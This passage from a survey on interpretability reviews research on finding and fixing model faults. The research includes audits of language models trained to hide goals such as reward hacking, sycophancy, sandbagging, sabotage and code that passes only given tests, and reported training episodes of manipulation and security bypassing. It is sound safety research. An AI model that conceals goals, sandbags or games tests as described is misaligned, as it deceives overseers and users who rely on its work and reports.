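Sparse autoencoders could help people notice faults, because they produce a list of features without anyone specifying what to look for. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features helped detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test examples included unfamiliar jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

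They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the internal activity at one point in the network. They expected a few meaningful features to be less likely than the probe to pick up coincidences. But the probe had an almost perfect AUC of 0.999 on the new examples, and no single autoencoder feature did as well. Detectors that used about 20 features fitted the original data but were clearly worse on the new examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Because of these and other negative results, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

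The autoencoders did reveal a fault in the data. One of the best features for separating harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a detector could have relied on punctuation. Smith and colleagues corrected this and similar differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found such faults about as well with simpler methods, such as reading the texts to which a linear probe responded most strongly.

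An autoencoder also can't reveal a fault if it has no feature for that fault. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three designs recovered only 7–9% of these features while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can notice a fault that a language model conceals. They trained a model to pursue a goal and not to reveal it. The goal involved reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model, and three found it.

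Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent replaced the human auditors. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to its success. But the researchers had used this test to develop the agent, so the figures may not apply to other models.

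In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained each of 56 language models to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

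| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated openings for replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods in which a second language model writes many varied prompts. These prompts make the model under investigation continue a plain text, write the user's next message, or continue a reply from a given opening. Without the second language model, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat. Honesty steering is a white-box method because it works on the network's internal activity, adding a pattern meant to make the answers more honest. However, the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

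White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Automated text completion reached 86.6% on the same group. On the models trained most strongly against admitting their behaviour, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In the easiest group, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 of 16 with automated text completion. The autoencoder's features for regulation and criticism of government helped the agent choose what to ask. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about code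 and missed the cheating. As with the data scientists, having the right clue was not enough to find the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between having a clue and using it may narrow as agents become more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports the opposite ranking for a different fault, sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained models to sandbag by imitating weaker models, and another team tried to identify which models were sandbagging. Reading transcripts and asking the models to admit to sandbagging had very little success. Linear probes worked better until the first team gave some models odd habits that caused false alarms.

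The Institute's summary also calls sparse autoencoders useful for identifying sandbagging. The full paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), is more cautious because the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The results may differ from AuditBench's because a model that flatters users does so in ordinary conversation, while a model that imitates a weaker one well leaves little in its answers for an auditor to find.

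People may not need interpretability tools to find faults that a model does not hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. The auditor read the most suspicious ones and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because thousands of other conversations obscured the few incriminating ones.

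Developers have also begun to use a model's internal features to choose which conversations to examine. *White-Box Interpretability* is a set of notes on the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. According to the notes, Anthropic flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active and found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one transcript, a feature for guilt and shame responded to words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. A monitor that reads only the text might have flagged the same passage, so Anthropic would have to count the episodes such a monitor missed to measure what the features add.

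### Repairing the fault and checking the repair

There is less evidence about repairing faults than about finding them. Orgad and colleagues hope that interpretability will let engineers change only the parts of a network responsible for a fault, which would be cheaper than retraining and less likely to cause new problems, but they admit this is not yet fully practical. They also cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

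They report more success with influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model. In a 2025 study of robot learning, Agia and colleagues used influence functions to remove harmful demonstrations and achieved the best results to date with 33% of the original data. This method fixed the data, so it did not require understanding the robot's network.

An engineer can sometimes repair a model without locating the fault. In the sandbagging game, further training on one correct example from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. This training also improved some harmless models, so the AI Security Institute considers the method more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The method needs examples of correct answers, which may not exist for open-ended tasks.

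Engineers can mostly check a repair without looking inside the model. If they retrain the horse classifier to ignore the tag, they can paste the tag onto cars again and see whether the prediction changes. They would also need to test the model on pictures from other collections, since it may now rely on another shortcut, such as the hurdles in many riding pictures. New heatmaps could suggest what to test next.

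### Fewer hours of debugging, or fewer hours overall

Finding faults is only one part of maintenance, so a tool that speeds it up may not lower technical debt. The tool could also create more work than it saves. In an invented example, a team spends six hours locating each of ten faults a year, and an explanation tool cuts this to three hours, which saves 30 hours. But the tool also raises 20 false alarms, which take an hour each to investigate, and needs 15 hours of upkeep, so the team loses five hours a year. With 30 faults and the same false alarms and upkeep, it would save 55 hours.

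The experiments provide only some of the figures needed for this calculation. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps can cause false alarms, and honesty steering also caused them in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their sparse autoencoders in several stages before an agent could use it, and a maintenance budget would have to include that work. None of these studies followed a system long enough to measure whether its owners saved time.

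Hours are also a poor measure of some benefits. An interpretation that stops a hospital from sending asthmatic patients home is worthwhile even if it makes the system more expensive to maintain. But that benefit is safety, and advocates who promise lower technical debt need evidence that interpretations reduce the cost of maintenance.

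## Turning an interpretation into a training constraint

Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered that their horse classifier relied on a tag in the corner of the pictures, but they did not go on to correct it. A developer who knows about such a tag can forbid the model to use it and train again. This is the third benefit that advocates of interpretability promise, and the whole process is a loop:

1. Train a model.
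2. Interpret it, either by reading it directly or with a post-hoc explanation.
3. Ask someone who knows the subject whether the model should be using what it uses.
4. Add a constraint, or revise an old one.
5. Retrain.
6. Test the new model under changed conditions, such as on horse pictures without the tag, then return to step 2.

In round t of the loop, the training problem is to

minimise L(θ) subject to gⱼ(θ) ≤ bⱼ for every constraint j in Cₜ

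Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and L for its average error on the training data. Each gⱼ measures how much the model uses something, such as the tag, and bⱼ is the most the developer will allow. The constraints are adaptive because the developer can revise the list Cₜ after each round.

Strict limits are hard to enforce in a neural network, so researchers usually add a penalty to the error instead:

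minimise L(θ) + Σ λⱼ · gⱼ(θ)

A larger λⱼ increases the penalty for using what the constraint forbids. The model may still use it if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

### A shortcut in two inputs

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal the outcome y in every training example, and y has mean 0 and variance 1. The first input is a real measurement of the thing to be predicted, and the second is a tag that happens to match it. A developer fits a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on all the weights:

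loss = average of (y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + 0.01 · (w₁² + w₂²)

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression prefers equal weights, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0², so both weights come out just under 0.5. Then conditions change, and x₂ becomes independent noise with a variance of 1. The expected squared error rises from almost 0 to

(1 − 0.5)² + 0.5² = 0.5

Someone who reads the weights and knows that x₂ is only a tag can add a penalty of λ · w₂². With λ = 1, the weights become 0.98 and 0.01, and the error under the new conditions drops to about 0.0005.

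This improvement would not show up on held-back data from the original source, where the penalised model is very slightly worse than the original, with an error of 0.0001 compared with 0.00002. An engineer who chose λ by ordinary validation would therefore set it to zero. Both the reason to penalise x₂ and the evidence that the penalty worked have to come from outside this data.

### Editing a curve by hand

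In an additive model, a person can change a curve without retraining. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a program for making such changes on screen. They use it to make the repairs that Caruana and colleagues had proposed for the pneumonia model, deleting the effect of asthma, smoothing the jump in risk at age 86, and removing the dip after 100 by giving the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones.

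The program shows how each edit affects a sample of patients. Removing the dip lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients and changed two correct predictions of survival into wrong predictions of death. The affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. The program displays such differences so that users can notice when an edit affects one group more than others.

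Removing the asthma input and retraining could let the model learn the same pattern from related inputs, such as wheezing. Editing the asthma curve avoids this, but it leaves the other curves with the shapes they had when they were fitted alongside the original asthma curve.

A doctor on the team also edited a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children. Predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104 °F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before treating for sepsis. The dip might have made these children look healthier than they were, so the doctor flattened it. The lowest blood pressure readings were probably errors, but the doctor still raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure because missing a case of sepsis is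 worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues point out that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so a model for that purpose might need edits that lower predicted risk.

They expected a large hospital to use an adapted version of the sepsis model. As with the pneumonia model, accuracy on old records can't show whether the edits help patients.

### Requiring a prediction to rise or fall

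A monotonicity constraint requires a curve f to satisfy f(a) ≤ f(b) whenever a is less than b. In GAM Changer, a user can select part of a curve and ask for the closest version that never falls. The program finds it with isotonic regression:

minimise Σ nᵢ · (new scoreᵢ − old scoreᵢ)² subject to new score₁ ≤ new score₂ ≤ …

where nᵢ is the number of patients in group i. Suppose three neighbouring groups have 100, 30 and 10 patients and scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The last two scores are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their weighted average, (30 · 0.5 + 10 · 0.3) / 40 = 0.45. The first score stays the same.

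The doctor chose this method over a straight line for the effect of fast breathing because a straight line would have erased a plateau at moderately raised rates. These rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, most of whom don't need treatment for sepsis.

A training algorithm can also enforce monotonicity from the start. Some boosted-tree programs reject any split that would break the rule. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, describes a workflow that combines post-hoc explanations with constrained boosted trees. Hall recommends checking monotonicity with partial dependence plots and with separate curves for individual cases. The separate curves are necessary because partial dependence plots show an average, which can hide exceptions. If raising an input adds 3 points for most people but subtracts 1 point for a few, the average still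 rises.

Constraining a model to be monotonic may improve its predictions by removing noise. One of seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer told Wang and colleagues that monotonicity had done this in models already in use. Two others wanted the constraint because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants, who might not understand an explanation based on an odd curve. For that purpose, the constraint would be useful even if it did not improve accuracy.

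### Penalising the gradient

A neural network has no curves to redraw, so Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, constrain its gradients instead. A person marks inputs that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them:

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ · log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ · Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual classification error, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. In the second term, Aₙᵢ is 1 if the person marked input i as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities change when that input changes slightly. The last term discourages large weights, as in ridge regression. In the linear example, the gradient of the prediction with respect to x₂ is w₂, so penalizing the squared gradient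 gives the earlier λ · w₂².

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to a corner of each image, with a shade that revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Because the researchers had added the squares themselves, they already knew what to mark as irrelevant. Marking the squares returned accuracy to about 96%.

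Marking every example may not be necessary. In a simpler test with coloured images, the researchers made the network switch from one rule to another by marking 50 examples, 0.2% of the dataset, as long as every training batch included some of them. They recommend setting λ₁ so that the first two terms are roughly equal in size, because validation data with the same shortcut are unreliable for choosing its value.

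They also propose a way to look for alternatives when nobody knows which inputs to forbid:

1. Train a network without marking any inputs.
2. For each example, mark every input whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked inputs.
4. Repeat, keeping the old marks, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert then has to judge the networks and choose among them. The method amounts to a deliberate search through the Rashomon set for models that use different inputs. The coloured images followed two rules: the four corners matched, and the three pixels in the top middle all differed. The first network always learned the corner rule, and the second learned the top-middle rule. The third had no useful rule left and did no better than guessing. On the digits, the second network already ignored the grey squares,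 but some later ones began to use them again.

### Colour patches on skin images

A gradient describes small changes to single pixels, but a shortcut may involve many pixels together. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise a different explanation, called contextual decomposition. It follows a group of inputs, S, through the network's layers and splits the final score into two parts:

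score = β(S) + γ(S)

β(S) is the contribution of the group and γ(S) is everything else. The user sets a target for the group's contribution, usually zero, and training penalises the distance from it. The method needs less memory than a gradient penalty because it does not require gradients of gradients.

Rieger and colleagues applied the penalty to a real shortcut in a collection of 21,654 skin images. About half of the harmless growths had colourful patches next to them, while none of the cancers did. Software located the patches automatically by their colour. The table gives the AUC of each network:

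| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, after dropping training images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty performed best, but dropping the images with patches from training achieved half of its improvement on images without patches. The comparison may be unfair to the gradient penalty, because memory limits forced the researchers to train it with small batches and a low learning rate. A more direct test would be to paste patches onto images of cancers.

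The penalty raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31% on images of digits whose colours identified them in training but were inverted in testing. Guessing would score 10%, and the gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%. Rieger and colleagues admit that converting the images to greyscale would easily solve the problem, but they used the example because it let them measure how much a network relied on colour.

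### A biologist corrects a network

In explanatory interactive learning, a person gives feedback during training. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop in which the program picks an example and shows the person its prediction and an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects it. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts of the example that should not have mattered. The program then applies a gradient penalty to those parts or creates counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the marked parts changed but the same label.

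The two kinds of correction worked equally well on pictures of clothes with misleading squares in the corners. Accuracy on test images, where the squares were random, was 48% without corrections, 85% with the gradient penalty, 82% with one counterexample per image, and 85% with three. The user's answers in this experiment were simulated and always correct.

The team also studied a shortcut that nobody had put in the data on purpose. They trained networks to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. Each piece of leaf lay on agar, a jelly that keeps it alive. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light for each pixel. Its accuracy was 99%, suspiciously high for such a difficult task. Heatmaps showed that it recognised the infected samples by the agar. A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification,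 and the team retrained the network with a penalty for using anything outside the leaf.

They had no test images without this shortcut, so they made some by replacing the background:

| Test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

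Guessing would score 50%. In this one case, the researchers found a real fault, had an expert judge it, retrained the network and tested it under changed conditions. The test is much stronger evidence that the repair worked than the new heatmaps alone would have been.

When the team applied the same correction to a network that used ordinary colour photographs, no penalty setting they tried made it ignore the background completely. Infected and healthy leaves differ most at wavelengths that such photographs don't record. The network therefore had less valid information to fall back on, and a constraint can't add information that is missing from the data.

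### Predicting through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models restrict what a model can use through its structure. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one part of a model to estimate concepts that people have chosen, and another part to predict the outcome from those estimates alone. When they train both parts together, the loss is

loss = L(ŷ, y) + λ · Σⱼ Lⱼ(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

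where cⱼ is the true value of concept j, ĉⱼ is the model's estimate, and the prediction ŷ depends only on the estimates. On 36,369 knee X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. The typical error in grading arthritis from 0 to 3 was 0.42, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. A doctor can also correct a concept and see the prediction change. In a simulation, correcting two concepts lowered the error to about 0.3.

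To test for shortcuts, Koh and colleagues pasted pictures of birds from 200 species onto new backgrounds. Each species had one kind of background in training and a different one in testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test pictures and the concept model 48%. The concepts helped because many species share features such as black wings, so each feature appeared against many backgrounds in training. But the concept model's error rate was still high, and the researchers do not expect every choice of concepts to make a model more robust.

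The bottleneck can also leak. If a model scores "bone spur" as 0.73 instead of answering yes or no, the exact number may carry other information about the X-ray. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind, task leakage, by the condition

I(Ĉⱼ; Y) > I(Cⱼ; Y)

which means that the estimated concept contains more information about the outcome than the true concept does. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage makes a model harder to interpret and to correct through its concepts. It isn't inevitable. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether models do better than guessing when their concepts are shuffled, among other checks. Its own design showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

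A low leakage score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had a task leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept model. ECBM scored low because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from the concepts.

Some newer models find their own concepts in the data, and these may include shortcuts. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let an expert delete unwanted concepts, such as the background in pictures of birds. Deletion is often not enough, because other concepts may carry the same information and the model may never have learned the right ones properly. Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model in three steps:

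1. Use the old model to score how strongly each deleted concept appears in each training picture.
2. Give more weight to pictures that break the link between the deleted concepts and the label.
3. Alter some of the pictures that follow the link, for example by blending in an unrelated background.

Suppose half of the pictures show waterbirds, half show landbirds, and 90% of each kind have the matching background. Waterbirds on water then make up 45% of the pictures. They would make up 25% if bird and background were unrelated, so each of these pictures gets a weight of 25/45 ≈ 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the pictures, so each of those gets a weight of 25/5 = 5, nine times as much.

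CBDebug improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 26% over the original model. The expert reads the concepts to decide what to remove, and CBDebug then reweights and alters the data rather than penalising an explanation.

### When the person is wrong

In the example with two inputs, the expert can't tell from the training data which input is the shortcut. If the expert wrongly penalises x₁, the weights become 0.01 and 0.98. The model still does well on the original data, but under the new conditions its error is 1.9, almost four times what it was without any constraint. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

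Experts also disagree. Wang and colleagues showed their seven data scientists a model for predicting loan repayment that gave people with almost no debt a lower score than people with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of repaying it. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one because they didn't want to "punish people with no debt". Another kept it, and another wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model" could add whatever relationship they wanted. GAM Changer records every edit and lets users undo it, but this doesn't settle who is right.

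Forbidding an input can fail even when the aim is widely shared. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on records from the COMPAS dataset to predict who would commit another crime. They wanted to reduce false alarms, meaning people whom the network labelled high-risk but who did not reoffend:

| Training | False alarms, Black defendants | False alarms, white defendants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
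| Ordinary | 47% | 22% | 67.8% |
| Race hidden | 44% | 23% | 68.5% |
| Penalty that encourages the use of race | 39% | 20% | 68.8% |

Hiding race left most of the gap in place. Encouraging the network to use race narrowed it more, probably because the network could then account for other differences between the groups, such as age. The exact ranking is uncertain because the results are averages of only five runs and varied by up to 4 percentage points. They do show that simply forbidding the use of race would not have solved the problem.

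### Better heatmaps without better predictions

Penalising a model's explanations may not change its behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever x₂ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and every training value of x₂ is close to either 0 or 1. The output is flat around each training example, so a penalty on the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero, even though x₂ alone decides every prediction. *Right for Better Reasons* criticises gradient penalties on similar grounds, arguing that gradients only approximate the boundary between classes. It instead constrains estimates of how training examples influence the model.

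Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether better explanations go with better predictions. They built two X-ray datasets with shortcuts. In the first, 90% of the training images of enlarged hearts came from one of two sources, and in the test images the relation was reversed. In the second, the angle of the X-ray predicted pneumonia in the same way. The researchers marked the relevant region of each image and compared several ways of making networks ignore the rest. Overlap measures how well the heatmap matched the marked region, with 1 for a perfect match:

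| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Images with everything outside the region scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalty if scrambling changes the network's internal activity | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask, a gradient penalty | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

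For pneumonia, GradMask produced the best heatmaps but predicted no better than guessing. The penalty on internal activity gave the best predictions, but its heatmaps were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. For enlarged hearts, these two methods improved both predictions and heatmaps, but training on scrambled images gave the highest AUC without improving the heatmaps. The gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues did not help with either disease.

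One possible reason is that a shortcut can lie inside the marked region. If two hospitals' machines produce different contrast, for instance, the difference shows in the lungs as well as the corners, and no mask can separate it from the disease. Viviano and colleagues also caution that their datasets were small and that the differences between training and test data were large. On artificial images with a shortcut in a fixed place, better heatmaps did accompany better predictions. *GridVQA-X* (2026) also reports success in a controlled setting. It used penalties to train one model to answer questions about pictures using the relevant objects and another to exploit planted clues, so that explanation methods could be tested on both.

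People may still want the explanation corrected. In an online study by Schramowski and colleagues, 106 participants watched a simulated AI learn a simple rule. Participants shown explanations that settled on a wrong rule held this against the AI, even though its predictions eventually became perfect. A developer who wants users' trust therefore has a reason to improve the heatmaps, even if doing so does not improve the model.

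### Better data and a new last layer

Once someone has named a shortcut, they can often remove it without penalising an explanation. In the example with two inputs, suppose x₂ had been noise in one out of ten training examples. Ridge regression would then have given weights of 0.95 and 0.04, with an error of about 0.004 under the new conditions. That error is slightly higher than with the penalty but far below 0.5, and nobody would have had to inspect the model. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) calls cleaning the data simpler and more effective than penalising a known shortcut. It adds that a network prevented from using one wrong reason may learn another, and proposes giving models the right reasons during training.

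Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, make an even smaller change by retraining only a network's last layer. They studied a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, in which only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures had the "wrong" background. An ordinary network correctly classified 74% of the test pictures in its worst group. Its worst-group accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background did as well on grey, but its worst-group accuracy on the original pictures was only 38%.

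The networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but gave too much weight to the background. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only this layer, on a small set of pictures in which bird and background are unrelated. Their method matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests, and the retraining takes minutes on a single graphics processor for large image networks. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) lists it among several remedies that do not rely on explanations, along with giving some training examples more weight and training for the worst-performing group.

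However, a developer must know that the background is the problem before collecting balanced pictures, and may only learn this from an interpretation. Such data may also be impossible to obtain. The sugar beet team had no images without the misleading agar, and a hospital can't ethically withhold care from asthmatic patients to get a cleaner training set. In such cases, a penalty or a hand-drawn curve may be the only option.

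Retraining the last layer can also leave part of the fault in place. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy for the worst group but left the models susceptible to shortcuts.

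## Interpretation-guided training of language models

A developer can stop an image classifier from using a tag in the corner of a picture because someone can mark the pixels the tag occupies. Flattery and dishonesty are harder to mark in a language model. No particular word amounts to flattery, for example. Researchers instead look for internal activity in the network that indicates the behaviour, and constrain that activity.

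At each layer, the network represents each piece of text as a vector h, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers often find a direction for a concept by comparing averages:

v = average h in texts with the concept − average h in texts without it

Researchers usually rescale the direction v to length 1. The dot product h · v then measures how strongly the concept is present. Alternatively, they can train a linear probe to tell the two kinds of text apart and use its weights as the direction.

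The same loop of training, interpreting, judging and constraining applies to language models, but the interpretations are less certain. Unlike a blood test, whose meaning is known, a direction in a network's activity has a label that is a hypothesis. Training can also change what the direction measures, because it changes the network that produces the activity.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) distinguishes what a model may rely on from what it may express. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its score on it. For a chatbot, a rule against harmful content should cover only what it writes, because it has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. Deleting the concept of harm from the model might make it less safe.

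### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and it can have surprising side effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims to prevent it without changing the data:

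1. Find candidate directions in the network's activity, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.
2. Read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and choose the directions that seem to stand for unwanted concepts.
3. Fine-tune on the original data, but remove those directions from the activity at every step: h′ = h − (h · v) v.
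4. Stop removing them once training is over.

For example, if a layer's activations are h = (3, 1) and the unwanted direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v from h gives h′ = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08), which has a dot product of 0 with v. Later layers then receive no activity along v, so training has to fit the data in some other way.

Casademunt and colleagues tested this method on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral Small 24B. Models trained with it on insecure code gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers as models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same code, and they learned the coding task equally well.

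The choice of concepts matters, at least in a related method for medical text. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) compares blocking two equal-sized sets of features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes. Predictions improved when the blocked features reflected artefacts in the records and worsened when they were related to mortality.

The timing of the intervention may also matter. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a small single-author study, setting four features to zero while the model wrote its answers left the unwanted behaviour at 88%, whereas setting features to zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability.

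### Supplying a trait so that the model need not learn it

Preventative steering does the reverse and adds the unwanted direction during training. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Persona Vectors*, with experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up. To calculate one for evil, researchers ask the model the same questions with an instruction to be evil and with an instruction to be helpful, then subtract the average activity in the second case from that in the first. During fine-tuning, they add a multiple of it at one layer:

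h′ = h + α · v

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the training data are easiest to fit when activity along the evil direction is 4, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training would raise the model's activity to 4. If the researchers add a vector that supplies the 4 during training, the fit is already good, so training doesn't change the model's own activity. When they stop adding the vector, activity returns to 0.

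Chen and colleagues found that this limited unwanted changes in character and did less damage to general ability than steering the finished model away from the trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested it independently. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions:

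| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Selected safe examples added | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9% | 16.5% | 9.8% | 17.9% |

Preventative steering reduced misalignment by 96.6% on average, and adding 5% of safe examples reduced it by 94.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is weak evidence that steering works better. The researchers chose safe examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, a method that does not require interpreting the models. In inoculation prompting, the nearest equivalent to preventative steering in plain language, the developer tells the model to be evil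 during training and drops the instruction afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) recommends it as simpler than steering because it only changes the prompt. It worked less well here, though better on a 32-billion-parameter model.

Steering also made it harder for the model to learn from the legal data. After ordinary fine-tuning on that data, 22.7% of its answers to legal questions were misaligned, compared with 3.9% after steering. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback because the bad legal advice represents whatever a customer wants the model to learn. But on a harmless task, answering questions about Faroese texts, the steered model got 48.8% correct, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary one.

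Adding the evil vector interfered much more with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. This training normally raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on school maths from 66% to 91%. With a weak evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with the strength used in the other experiments it fell to 38%. This is probably because the vector distorts the attempts the model has to learn from. Adding safe examples or an inoculation prompt did not cause this harm. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that adding selected safe examples is the best method overall.

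### Sycophancy that nobody could find in the data

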